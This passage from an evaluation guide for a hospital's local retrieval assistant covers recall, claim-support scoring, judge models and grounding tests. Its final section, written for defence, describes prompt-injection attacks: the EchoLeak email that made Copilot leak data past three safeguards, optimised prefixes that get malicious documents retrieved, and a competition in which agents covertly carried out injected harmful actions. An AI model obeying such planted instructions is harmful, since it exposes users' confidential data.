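The operator averages this over its questions, but someone first has to decide which passages are relevant to each one. A generated question comes with a known source passage, although near-copies of that passage may answer it too. For a real question, people have to search for the relevant passages. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponed exams. Three annotators read every passage in its collection without seeing what the retriever had returned, which was possible because there were only ten. The hospital has 2.2 million passages, so its staff could instead label the top results of several different retrievers, but the measured recall will be too high if all of those retrievers miss the same relevant passage.

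Small collections inflate the score in another way. The exam chatbot's retriever reached a recall@6 of 0.875, but picking six of the ten passages at random would give 0.600. Anyone who tests on a small stand-in corpus should report the random score as well.

Higher recall doesn't guarantee better answers. When Fischer and colleagues changed the embedding model in Munin, their assistant for research groups, recall@10 rose from 0.44 to 0.73, but the share of correct answers rose by only 7.5 percentage points. The generator therefore needs a score of its own:

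support rate = (supported claims) / (all claims)

Suppose the assistant answers the nurse's question about observation time with three claims, and the corpus has two relevant passages. One is the section of the infusion protocol on observation, which the retriever ranks second. The other is the section on patients who have reacted to similar drugs, which the retriever misses. The retriever also returns the protocol for a different antibody drug, ranked fourth.

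| Claim in the answer | Closest retrieved passage | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient stays for two hours after a first infusion | Observation section, rank 2, gives two hours | Yes |
| Staff check blood pressure every 30 minutes | Observation section, rank 2, gives 30 minutes | Yes |
| A patient who has reacted to a similar drug stays for four hours | Protocol for another drug, rank 4, gives four hours | No |

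The retriever found one of the two relevant passages, so recall@5 is 1/2. Two of the three claims are supported, so the support rate is 2/3. The last claim may be true, if the missing section also prescribes four hours, but no retrieved passage confirms it. The low recall suggests that the retriever caused the unsupported claim. If the missing section had been among the five passages, the generator would be the more likely cause.

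In the TREC comparison, Thakur and colleagues gave each sentence 1 point if its citation fully supported it, 0.5 if the support was partial, and 0 if there was none. Weighted precision is the total divided by the number of citations, and weighted recall is the total divided by the number of sentences. If the assistant cited the protocol for its first two sentences and nothing for the third, its precision would be 2/2 and its recall 2/3. A system can therefore raise its precision by leaving doubtful sentences uncited. One TREC submission scored 0.698 on precision and 0.445 on recall.

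There are also two ways to combine scores from many answers. Suppose the assistant's next answer has 20 claims, all supported. Averaging the two answers' rates gives (0.67 + 1) / 2, or 83%. Pooling the claims gives 22/23, or 96%, because the longer answer contributes most of them. The pooled figure estimates the share of claims staff read that are supported, while the average estimates the share supported in the answer to a typical question. Fischer and colleagues chose the average so that a three-claim answer counts as much as a twenty-claim one.

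Neither figure gives the share of answers in which every claim is supported. That share matters because a nurse may act on any claim in an answer. With one of Munin's models, the average support rate was 63%, but only 20% of answers had every claim supported. An operator should report this share too, and count abstentions separately because they contain no claims to score.

### A judge on the operator's own machines

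The hospital's staff don't have time to check thousands of claims, so most of the work falls to a judge model. A hosted judge would export the passages it checks, so the operator runs a local one, which works in three steps:

1. Software splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own. "It lasts two hours" has to become "Observation after a first infusion lasts two hours", because the judge receives each claim without the rest of the answer.
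2. The judge receives one claim and one passage, and returns a score for how likely the passage is to support the claim. It repeats this for each retrieved passage.
3. If the highest score is above a fixed cut-off, the claim counts as supported.

The nurse's answer, with three claims and five passages, takes 15 checks.

Fischer and colleagues used MiniCheck-Flan-T5-Large, a model built for this task. Its developers had GPT-4 write training examples with realistic factual errors (*MiniCheck*, 2024). From these, the model learned to check each fact in a claim and to combine information from several sentences. On a benchmark assembled from earlier fact-checking datasets, it matched GPT-4's accuracy at a 400th of the cost. With 770 million parameters at two bytes each, it needs about 1.5 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary workstation has.

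Operators can also use a general-purpose model that is free to download. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) compared five such models with a human annotator on 492 sentences from summaries. The most accurate, Qwen3-32B, differed from the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B differed on up to 29%.

Checking a claim against one passage at a time introduces errors in both directions. A claim that combines facts from two passages fails because neither passage supports all of it, which is why Fischer and colleagues treat their support rates as lower bounds. But each extra passage gives the judge another chance to pass a claim wrongly. If the judge wrongly found support in 1% of its comparisons, independently each time, an unsupported claim would pass 5% of the time with five passages and 26% of the time with thirty. Munin typically collected 26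 to 38 passages per question when the model ran its own searches, compared with five in the simple version, so its support rates may not be lower bounds.

An incomplete log of what the generator read also distorts the score. In their first test, Fischer and colleagues used a list of search tools that omitted two recent additions, so the judge never received the passages those tools had found. Munin's own searches therefore appeared to improve support by only one or two percentage points over simple retrieval. The result recurred in three runs with two models because every run had the same gap. With the complete log, the improvement was 26 points for one model and 34 for the other.

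### Validation on public text

Before relying on the judge, Fischer and colleagues tested it on 120 responses from RAGTruth, a public collection in which people have marked the unsupported parts of text written by language models. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen sound response above a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, and they had set 0.70 as the minimum. The judge scored 0.950 on question answering, but only 0.708 on summarising documents and 0.723 on turning structured data into text.

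If the 120 responses cover all three tasks, each of these figures is based on a few dozen cases. AUROC also measures only how well the judge ranks responses. The support rate depends on where the operator sets the cut-off, so a judge with an AUROC of 0.950 can still pass far too many claims.

The gap between tasks suggests that the best figure may not hold at the hospital. The nurse's query is a question-answering task, but the passage that answers it may be a dosing table, and a question about a patient's stay may call for a summary of several notes. Clinical notes are also full of abbreviations and negations, such as "no reaction to prev. inf.", which a judge trained on ordinary prose may misread. RAGTruth is a general-domain collection, and Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that they applied the judge to scientific answers without validating it on any. The hospital would also be using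 a judge that had not been validated on its material until its staff had labelled some claims.

Fischer and colleagues add that a second judge would have meant sending data off site. That is true of a hosted judge, but an operator with enough hardware can run a second one locally. Comparing two judges is useful because even the largest models disagree. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, had GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 score the same 220 answers for faithfulness to the retrieved text, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.44. The choice of judge changed the absolute scores but not the broad comparisons between systems.

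### How well judges agree with people

Two raters who both pass most claims will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the raters agree on a share pₒ of the cases, and chance alone would make them agree on a share pₑ, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Thakur and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons for support, evaluating 45 submissions on 36 topics. On 22 topics, human assessors graded 6,742 sentence-passage pairs without help, using three grades, and GPT-4o gave the same grade in 56% of cases. The published counts imply 34% agreement by chance, so κ is about 0.33. On the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The topics differ, but agreement probably rose because people tend to accept a grade they have already seen.

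GPT-4o graded more leniently than the human assessors. It found no support in 18% of the pairs that the assessors graded unaided, while they found none in 35%. With the same weights as before, the overall support score is 64% from GPT-4o's grades and 53% from the human grades. Both sets of grades still ranked the submissions similarly, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79. An operator could have used GPT-4o to choose between two systems whose scores were not too close, but not to state how often either system's answers were supported.

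*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) found much closer agreement. It compared 54 models with three trained annotators on 1,994 answers. The annotators agreed with one another at a κ of 0.801, and the best models matched that level. The highest score, 0.813, came from Mixtral 8x22B, which an operator can run on its own hardware. These results show that a local model can judge an answer well by comparing it with a reference answer. Searching a long passage for support is harder, so they don't show that a local model can judge support well.

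Agreement was lower for the exam chatbot, although the task was closer to the hospital's. Farinas and colleagues had three people and GPT-5.4 score how well the knowledge base supported each of 39 answers, on a scale from 0 to 2. All three people agreed on the score for 90% of the answers. GPT-5.4 matched their consensus on 28 of the 39, with a κ of 0.400. For a second version of the chatbot, κ was 0.389. The average scores were almost the same, at 1.63 for the people and 1.67 for GPT-5.4, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. A similar average is therefore poor evidence that a judge scores individual answers correctly.

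Human assessors make mistakes too. Thakur and colleagues had another person reassess 537 of the pairs on which GPT-4o and the original assessor disagreed. On the topics graded without help, this person agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the assessor in 31%. Some assessors had overlooked a statement in the middle of a passage, and others seemed to have relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as treating "police" and "security specialists" as the same, or ignoring the end of a sentence. One more person's opinion doesn't settle who was right, but it is enough to show that a single human grade shouldn't be treated as the truth.

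Zhang and colleagues found a more systematic human error. Many datasets have one label for a whole summary, which should be "faithful" only if every sentence is. The labels often reflected something more like an average, so a summary with one false sentence among several true ones could still be labeled "faithful". Across four datasets, 2% to 40% of "faithful" summaries had at least one sentence that all five models rejected. An annotator checked 78 of these rejected sentences and found that 61 were unsupported.

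The hospital's staff should therefore label individual claims without seeing the judge's verdict. Two people should independently label at least part of the sample, then discuss any disagreements.

### Correcting the judge with a small sample

An operator can run a quick but biased judge on many claims, have cleared staff (employees who may read the documents) label a few accurately, and use those labels to estimate how far off the judge's pass rate is. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. ARES, a 2024 evaluation framework that Thakur and colleagues cite as an example of custom-trained judges, was an early use of it for retrieval systems.

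Suppose the hospital's judge passes 92% of 2,000 claims. Staff then label another 200, drawn at random from the same kind of answers, and the judge scores those as well:

| 200 labelled claims | Staff: supported | Staff: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: supported | 170 | 12 | 182 |
| Judge: not supported | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

The judge passes 91% of this sample and the staff pass 86%, so the judge is 5 points too generous. The corrected estimate subtracts those 5 points from the large sample:

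92% + (86% − 91%) = 87%

Its uncertainty has two sources. The size of the correction is itself an estimate from 200 claims, and the 92% comes from a finite sample. For each labelled claim, let d be the staff's verdict minus the judge's, with 1 for supported and 0 for not. Then d is −1 for 12 claims, +1 for 2 and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 14/200 − 0.05² = 0.0675. The variance of the judge's verdicts on the large sample is 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736. The 95% margin of error is

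1.96 × √(0.0675/200 + 0.0736/2,000) = 0.038, or 3.8 points.

The 200 labels alone would give 86%, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14/200), or 4.8 points. To reach 3.8 points without the judge, staff would have to label about 320 claims. At two minutes per claim, the judge saves them four hours.

The saving depends on how often the judge and the staff disagree. With 24 disagreements (12%) instead of 14, and the same 5-point bias, the margin would be slightly wider than with the labels alone. That rate is within the range Zhang and colleagues measured for Qwen3-32B. A refinement of the method avoids this problem by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the labelled sample, so that a poor judge has little influence.

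The correction fixes the overall rate but not the individual verdicts. In the example, the judge's verdicts match the staff's on 93% of claims, but it misses 12 of the 28 unsupported ones. The hospital could report the 87% to its board, but it couldn't rely on the judge to catch unsupported claims before they reach a nurse.

The correction also inherits any mistakes in the labels, and it applies only to the system and the kind of question in the sample. An operator shouldn't reuse it after an update. When Farinas and colleagues replaced the chatbot's compressed local model with a full-precision hosted version, the human raters' average score for correctness rose from 1.24 to 1.43 out of 2, but the judge's rose much less. Agreement between the judge and the raters on support barely changed, but an operator can't know in advance which scores will drift.

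### Keeping claims from one question together

The margin of 3.8 points was calculated as if the claims were independent, but all the claims in an answer depend on the same retrieved passages. If the retriever misses the infusion protocol, every claim about the infusion may fail at once. Four claims from one answer therefore provide less information than four claims from four answers.

If each question contributes m claims, and the values within a question have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four claims per question and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9. The margin grows by the square root of that factor, from 3.8 points to 5.2, so ignoring the correlation would understate the margin by more than a quarter.

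Real answers vary in length, and nobody knows the correlation beforehand, so resampling is easier than using the formula. The operator draws questions at random, with replacement, until it has as many as in the original set, and keeps all the claims from each question every time it is drawn. For a corrected estimate, the operator does this separately for the labelled and unlabelled sets and then recalculates the 87%. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Resampling single claims would separate claims that belong to the same question and make the interval too narrow.

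Fischer and colleagues resample by question in this way. To compare two systems, they run both on the same questions and resample the differences, which removes the variation caused by differences in question difficulty. Two of Munin's models had almost the same accuracy, 86.9% and 87.4%, but the first had a support rate 8.8 points higher, with an interval from 3.7 to 13.7.

Resampling gives no useful interval when a system makes no errors, because every resample also scores 100%. For such cases, Fischer and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which allows for errors the sample happened to miss. For 100 successes out of 100, it runs from 96.3% to 100%.

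Intervals of this kind don't cover the variation between repeated runs of the same system. Fischer and colleagues asked one model the same 199 questions on consecutive days, without documents, and it answered 42.2% correctly on one day and 38.7% on the other. If the support rate changes by three points after an update to the hospital's assistant, the operator should run both versions several times before attributing the change to the update.

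## Grounding tests whose right answer is known in advance

An operator needs a judge because it usually doesn't know beforehand what a sound answer would be, but for some questions it can arrange to know by changing the corpus. If it removes every document that gives the observation time, the assistant should abstain when asked for that time. If it adds a notice about a machine that doesn't exist, the assistant should be able to repeat the notice's contents. A short program can check most of these results by matching text, so the tests need neither a judge nor a person who reads the corpus.

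### Changing a copy of the index

The operator makes such changes in a copy, because a nurse who came across an invented instruction in the live system might follow it. Each test has the same five steps:

1. Copy the index and the software around it to a machine inside the perimeter.
2. Run the test questions on the unchanged copy, and store the answers, the citations and the retrieved passages.
3. Remove, add or edit one document per question.
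4. Run the same questions again with the same settings.
5. Compare the two sets of answers and delete the copy, which contains the whole confidential corpus.

Copying the index alone isn't enough. UNICC's *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM RAG Deployment* (2026), an audit by the United Nations' computing centre and the Swiss university EPFL, covered an assistant that answers from World Bank documents. It argues that the safety of such a system depends on how the model, the retriever, the connecting software and the safeguards interact, so nobody can infer it from tests of the model. The copy therefore needs the same prompts and filters as the live assistant. Even then, it can differ in several ways:

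- **Permissions.** A test that runs under an administrator's account can retrieve documents that a nurse may not open. The operator should use a test account with a nurse's rights.
- **Caches.** Munin, the research assistant that Fischer and colleagues built, stores summaries of papers it has read. A summary can outlast the document it came from, so the copy needs an empty cache.
- **Ranking signals.** Fischer and colleagues also tried a ranking formula that gave 30% of the weight to how often other papers in the corpus cited a paper. A newly planted document has no citations, and in a hospital it would have no history of clicks, so it may rank lower than a real document with the same text.
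- **Fresh documents.** The live index keeps changing. Every fifteen minutes, Munin's maintenance software moves suspicious records out of the searchable corpus, including very short ones. A copy without that software could keep a planted notice that the live system would remove.

Answers also vary between runs of the same system, so the operator should run the unchanged copy twice to estimate how many answers change by chance.

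### Withheld documents

Fischer and colleagues took 50 questions that each depend on a single paper. They asked each question once with the full index and once with a copy that lacked the 49 source papers and the 2,247 passages cut from them. Before every run, a program checked that all 49 papers were in the full index and absent from the copy, because a question becomes answerable again if its paper remains in even one place. This happened when the developers added a separate index of passages to Munin that the removal procedure didn't yet cover, and the test was invalid until they noticed.

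The informative questions are those that the assistant answered correctly while the paper was there:

| After removal of the source paper | Qwen3.6 | Qwen3.8 | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly before | 32 | 27 | 20 |
| Abstained | 28 (88%) | 24 (89%) | 16 (80%) |
| Still answered correctly | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Answered wrongly | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Not classified | 0 | 0 | 2 |

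A program detected abstentions by searching for a list of refusal phrases, and people resolved the ambiguous cases. With so few questions, the 95% interval for Qwen3.8 runs from 78% to 100%. To get a margin of 5 points around 89%, an operator would need about 150 questions that its assistant answers correctly with its documents present. Qwen3.8 answered 54% of the questions correctly with the papers present, so at that rate the operator would have to start with nearly 280 questions.

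The abstention rate with the documents missing is only meaningful next to the rate with them present, because an assistant that abstains too readily does well when documents are missing. Qwen3.8 abstained on 42% of the 50 questions even when the paper was in the index. A hospital would want both numbers, since nurses soon stop using an assistant that declines questions it could answer.

Fischer and colleagues blocked all outbound network access during this test. A paper they had removed from the index was still on the web, and an assistant that found it there would have answered correctly without its ability to abstain being tested. On the full set of 199 questions, Qwen3.8 left 55 unanswered without network access and answered 41 of those correctly once it could search the web. The block has to be in the software because the models kept trying to search the web while access was off. At a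 hospital, the block also keeps test questions from reaching a search company.

The test is also useful for checking updates. When Munin's developers added an explicit step for recognising that a source is not in the corpus, abstention on questions with a missing source rose from 20% to 67%. They report that they would not have found the earlier weakness by measuring accuracy alone.

Hospital documents repeat one another more than research papers do. If the operator removes the infusion protocol, a pharmacy notice or an old email may still contain the two-hour figure, and the assistant would be right to answer from it. A program can list the passages the assistant cites after the removal, and cleared staff can check them and remove any that contain the answer. If the assistant still writes "two hours" when no remaining document contains that figure, the answer probably came from its training.

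### Leave-one-out tests without a live index

Testing the model with a small artificial knowledge base takes less engineering than removing documents from a working copy. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) describes software that breaks documents into single facts and has a model write one question and answer for each. The software discards pairs that resemble one another, so that ideally no remaining pair reveals the answer to another. It then asks each question with the pair that answers it left out of the knowledge base.

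Foo and colleagues built 331 pairs from Singapore government material on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving, and tested GPT-4o with several prompts and retrieval methods:

| Prompt | Material supplied | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Cite a source or say there is none | Nothing | 1.8% |
| Cite a source or say there is none | Five most similar pairs | 40.2% |
| Rely only on the material supplied | All remaining pairs | 49.2% |
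| Rely only on the material supplied | Five most similar pairs | 60.7% |

Even with the best combination, GPT-4o answered 39% of the questions whose answers were missing. Only a third of its answers were at least partly correct, so roughly 26 of every 100 such questions got a mostly wrong answer. The stricter prompt alone raised abstention by 20 points, which suggests that operators should test their assistants with the exact prompt they use in production.

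Foo and colleagues use a model to recognise abstentions and grade the remaining answers. Recognising an abstention is much easier than judging whether the documents support an answer, because abstention is already known to be the right response.

These rates aren't comparable with Munin's. Foo and colleagues supplied question-and-answer pairs instead of passages from real documents, so their test doesn't cover how a particular system splits, ranks or reads its files and is better suited to choosing a model. *Responsible AI Bench*, run by GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, uses the same design on 331 pairs and has evaluated 79 models, most recently in August 2026. The average score is 58%, and the listed models range from 24% to 70%. GovTech also grades the answers of models that don't abstain, so the score isn't a pure abstention rate, but it gives no reason to assume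 that a recent model will abstain reliably.

### Invented references

Staff often ask for a document by name, and an assistant may supply something plausible when the document doesn't exist. Fischer and colleagues tested this with 100 invented papers. For 80 of them, the question included a DOI, the identifier that publishers give to articles. They had checked the official registry to confirm that none of these DOIs had been issued. The other 20 questions described a paper by its title and main claim. The assistant had network access, which made the task harder because it could find similar papers on the web.

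Qwen3.6 refused correctly on 98 questions and Qwen3.8 on all 100. The rate for gpt-oss-20b was at least 72%, but 20 of its turns ended without an answer to classify. Fischer and colleagues counted no fabricated citations of papers in the local corpus across the 300 responses.

That zero depends partly on the scoring rule. Of Qwen3.8's 100 refusals, 13 also cited a real paper from the corpus. The program counted these as correct because they contained a refusal phrase, and Fischer and colleagues read only four of them to see whether the assistant had offered the paper as related work or as the one requested. The three models also received the same 100 questions, so the result is weaker evidence than 300 independent successes.

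The hospital can run this test with invented notice numbers, such as "pharmacy notice 2291", after checking its document register to confirm that no real notice uses them. If the assistant summarises an invented notice, or attributes the number to a real notice, the program can flag the answer without access to any document text.

### Planted facts

A tester can withhold a document to see whether the assistant stops answering, or plant one to see whether the assistant can find and repeat information it could not have learned elsewhere.

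Suppose an evaluator writes an equipment notice for the hospital about the Orvell 6, a fluid warmer that doesn't exist. It tells staff to replace the filter after 137 hours of use. Before adding the notice, the evaluator asks how often staff should replace the filter, and the assistant should abstain. The evaluator then adds the notice and asks again, changes the number to 214, and asks a third time. The last two answers can combine in four main ways:

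| Answer with 137 in the notice | Answer with 214 in the notice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 137 hours | 214 hours | The assistant took the number from the notice |
| 137 hours | 137 hours | The old text survives in a cache or a second index |
| Abstains | Abstains | The retriever missed the notice, or the generator didn't use it |
| Another number | Another number | The generator invented the number or took it from a different document |

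The log of retrieved passages shows which of the two explanations in the third row is correct. If the notice is in the log, the retriever found it and the error is in the generator. The numbers are deliberately unusual because a model might guess that a filter lasts 100 hours, but it is very unlikely to guess 137 and then 214.

An evaluator learns little about a corpus of 200,000 documents from one notice. The evaluator should plant several dozen, in the formats that the hospital uses, and put them through the same scanning and indexing as real documents. If the assistant finds facts in emails but misses them in tables, the hospital knows what to repair. An outside auditor can write the notices after seeing only blank templates, so this is one of the few grounding tests that someone can design without access to the corpus.

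Real facts make the result harder to interpret because the model may already know them, so *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) begins with a run without retrieval, like the one described earlier for leaked questions. For planted facts, the evaluator can make the same check by asking each question before adding the notice, and should discard any question the model already answers correctly.

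Researchers disagree on what counts as success when a document contradicts what the model knows. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) measures how often a model keeps its own correct answer when the supplied text is wrong. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so in only 20% to 32% of cases on questions it could answer unaided, which the study treats as a weakness. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) deliberately alters the source texts and scores an answer as correct if it matches the altered text. The same answer could therefore pass one test and fail the other. The second rule is right for the hospital as long as the document is in force, because the hospital's protocols may differ from general medical practice for good reasons.

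Foo and colleagues object that texts written to contradict known facts are unrealistic, because a deployed system more often retrieves text that is on topic but insufficient to answer the question. A planted notice about an invented machine avoids contradicting known facts, but it is still easier to use than many real documents.

### Reliance on real documents

An assistant that repeats a planted fact can use its documents, but it may still answer the nurse's question from training. Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions for a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or draw on something else, such as another document or its memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer doesn't change, the citation shouldn't either.

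The hospital can test the first condition by changing "two hours" to "three hours" in the copied protocol. If the assistant answers "three hours", its answer depends on the protocol. If it still answers "two hours" and cites a pharmacy notice that says so, it has found another source. If it answers "two hours" but cites the altered protocol, the citation is false, and the assistant probably produced the number from memory. A program can tell these cases apart by checking the number and the citation.

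Wallat and colleagues tested the second condition with the planting probe described earlier, which appends words from an answer to another passage and checks whether the citation moves to that passage. In their September 2026 reproduction, Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so that each citation belonged to one claim. A program took four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer, choosing the run with the most characters, and appended them to another passage. After the rerun, it found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original and checked whether it cited the altered passage.

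A citation of the altered passage doesn't prove that the planted words attracted it, because the model might have cited that passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compare each result with a control run that has the same passages but not the planted words:

effect of planting = (citation rate with the words) − (citation rate without them)

Their results on one question set, Natural Questions, show how much the control can matter:

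| Passage that received the words | Cited with the words | Cited without them |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved, but not cited for that sentence | 52 of 371 (14%) | 0 of 371 |
| Taken from a different question | 40 of 371 (11%) | 0 of 371 |
| Already cited for a different sentence | 58 of 69 (84%) | 69 of 69 (100%) |

The 84% in the last row overstates the problem because it counts a citation anywhere in the answer, and the model had already cited every one of those passages for something else. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the original sentence, the rate fell to 13%, with none in the control.

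For the passages in the first row, the control rate is zero by design. They were selected from passages that the original answer did not cite for the sentence being tested. Removing the appended words restores the original input, and the model reproduced the original answer because it always chose the most probable next word. Many deployed assistants choose words with some randomness, so their operators have to measure the control rate by running the model again.

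The 14% in the first row and Khan and Bhuyan's rates on the other question sets are far below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found with Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters. Their prompt made the model predict which passages were relevant before it answered, and the target passages for the 57% came from those it had predicted to be relevant. Khan and Bhuyan used any retrieved passage that the answer had not cited for that sentence.

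The difference in scoring can explain only part of the gap. Wallat and colleagues counted only reruns in which the original phrase reappeared, which excluded 30% to 37% of them. Even if the model never cited the altered passage in the excluded reruns, including them would lower the 57% to between 36% and 40%, still far above all of Khan and Bhuyan's rates. Khan and Bhuyan also question the rule, because the selected words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers in their control runs, where nothing had been planted. Reappearance therefore shows only that the model repeated itself.

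Neither study shows what a moved citation means. After planting, the altered passage contains words from the answer, so a model told to answer from the passages may cite it because it is following that instruction. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading but did not check a sample by hand. The original source also remained in the input, so the model may have read the answer there and then attached the citation by matching words. In that case, its answer relied on the documents even though its citation was unreliable. For the hospital, changing the number in the protocol tests more directly where the answer comes from, and the planting probe is better used to test how the assistant assigns citations.

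An operator running the probe should append the words to the passage just before the generator receives it. Adding them to the indexed copy would change the passage's vector, and the retriever might then return different passages.

### Misread documents and faulty records

An assistant can pass all of these tests and still misread a document. Suppose the infusion protocol gives an infusion time of two hours, or four for patients who have reacted to a similar drug, and the nurse asks about a patient with such a reaction. The assistant ignores the exception and answers "two hours". It still passes the tests because its answer depends on the protocol. If the operator removes the protocol, it abstains, and if the operator changes the two hours to three, it answers "three hours" and cites the right document.

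In Munin, the component that reads papers must quote the exact sentence supporting its answer or report that it found nothing. Fischer and colleagues found that in about 9% of the answers it gave, it quoted a real sentence but misinterpreted it. Planted notices are unlikely to reveal such errors if each contains a single clear number. The evaluator can add exceptions and conflicting versions, but only those they think of.

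Planted documents are also cleaner than real ones. When Fischer and colleagues audited the papers that users had uploaded to Munin, their software flagged 22.4% of the records for incorrect titles. A manual review found that 30% to 40% of the flags were mistaken, which leaves roughly one record in seven with a wrong title. A retriever that finds every planted notice may still miss a protocol filed under the wrong title. To find misreadings and faulty records, the hospital still has to score answers to real questions about real documents, using a local judge and staff who are allowed to read the passages.

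## Measuring resistance to instructions planted in documents

In June 2025, the security group Aim Labs disclosed an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. An outsider could make Copilot send confidential data to a server on the internet by sending an employee a single email. According to the reconstruction in *EchoLeak* (2025), the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, because Copilot read it and followed the instructions inside.

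The email got past three defences. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions didn't detect it. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers, but it missed links in a less common format. Copilot also loads content only from approved addresses, so the attack sent the data to the attacker's server through an approved Microsoft Teams service. Analysts found no sign that anyone had used the attack on a real company.

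All three weaknesses were in the software around the language model, so the hospital has to plant test instructions in a full copy of its assistant and count how often they work.

### The two factors in the attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the system carries out the injected instruction. An attempt here means one question, asked while one planted document is in the index. It succeeds only if the retriever returns the planted document and the generator then follows the instruction, so the rate is a product:

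attack success rate = P(retrieved) × P(followed | retrieved)

The second term is the probability that the model follows the instruction once it has the document. Suppose an evaluator makes 500 attempts on the hospital's assistant. The retriever returns the planted document in 150 of them, and the model follows the instruction in 15 of those. The two terms are 0.30 and 0.10, and their product, the attack success rate, is 3%.

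The hospital can't judge how safe it is from the 3% alone. Another hospital could have the same rate with factors of 0.03 and 1.00 if its retriever rarely found the planted documents but its model followed every instruction it received. If an attacker learned to write documents that always rank highly, the first hospital's rate would rise to 10% and the second's to 100%.

The evaluator can use the retrieval log to separate the two factors. For an assistant that runs its own searches, a document counts as retrieved if the model opened it at any point. If the indexing software rejects a document or strips out its hidden text, the document counts as not retrieved, and the evaluator should record the reason.

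### Why retrieval depends on the real corpus

Many injection tests place the malicious text directly in the model's input, so they don't measure whether the system would retrieve it. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured retrieval on 11 public collections ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 queries per collection, they added one malicious document and checked whether it appeared in the top five results.

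Malicious text was never retrieved without preparation. Chang and colleagues then added a short prefix to it. A program chose the prefix by trying many strings and keeping those that moved the document's vector closer to the query's. The program needed only ordinary access to the embedding model, and with OpenAI's model it cost about $0.21 per query. On seven of the collections, a prefix of five to ten tokens put the document in the top five almost every time. On the two hardest, a prefix of about 15 tokens usually put it there more than 80% of the time.

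A tester who plants crude documents could therefore report an attack success rate of zero for an assistant that obeys everything it reads.

The attack's success depended on how well the genuine documents matched the query, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. Chang and colleagues call this match corpus competition and measure it as the similarity between the query and the fifth-ranked genuine document, since a planted document needs a higher score than that to enter the top five. The average was about 0.64 in a collection of medical texts where the attack never failed. In MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, it was about 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and up to 0.82 where it failed.

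The same planted passage can therefore succeed on one hospital question and fail on another:

| Question | Fifth-ranked genuine passage | Planted passage | Retrieved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation time after an infusion, real corpus | 0.82 | 0.78 | No |
| Observation time after an infusion, stand-in corpus | 0.70 | 0.78 | Yes |
| Alarm code on a rarely used pump, real corpus | 0.61 | 0.78 | Yes |

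These scores are invented, but the pattern is likely in practice. The hospital's mailboxes hold many emails that quote the infusion protocol, and these emails displace the planted passage from the search results. A stand-in corpus without those emails would give the wrong result for the first question, so the evaluator has to measure this factor on a copy of the real index.

The experiments assume an attacker who knows the wording of the query and can test text against the embedding model. When Chang and colleagues built the prefix with a small Qwen model and tried it on OpenAI's model, the retrieval rate was 10%. Prefixes built with OpenAI's model worked better on other models, with an average retrieval rate of 74% across the models tested. The experiments used vector search alone, so they don't show how a retriever with keyword search would respond.

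The hospital could plant two versions of each document. The first is one that an outsider who knows only the topic could write. For the second, the evaluator uses the hospital's embedding model to raise the document's rank, as a well-informed employee might. The two retrieval rates give a range for the first factor.

Chang and colleagues also ran the attack from start to finish on 11 language models, with a planted document that told the model to answer every question with the same word. They counted a success only if the model did not already give that answer with the clean collection. The success rate was often close to 100%, but it was lower on MS MARCO, where the retriever returned the planted document less often. The models were openly available and had up to 32 billion parameters. An operator might run models like these on its own machines, although several are now old.

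### Measuring obedience outside the perimeter

The second factor depends mainly on the generator, its prompt and the filters around it. If the hospital's generator is available elsewhere, a tester can give it the assistant's prompt, passages from a stand-in corpus and a planted document, without using any confidential text.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, measured this factor in a public competition. They prepared 41 scenarios in which a model was partway through a task, such as sorting emails or fixing software. Each scenario included an email, file or web page with a gap, and participants wrote the text that filled it. The text was therefore always in the model's input, and no retriever had to find it.

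In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model carried out a specified harmful action and its final reply gave no hint of it. A program checked the action, and a model judged the reply. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts by 464 participants, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every one of the 13 models failed at least some of the time, and the rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%:

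| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 12,000 | about 19,600 |
| Successful attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
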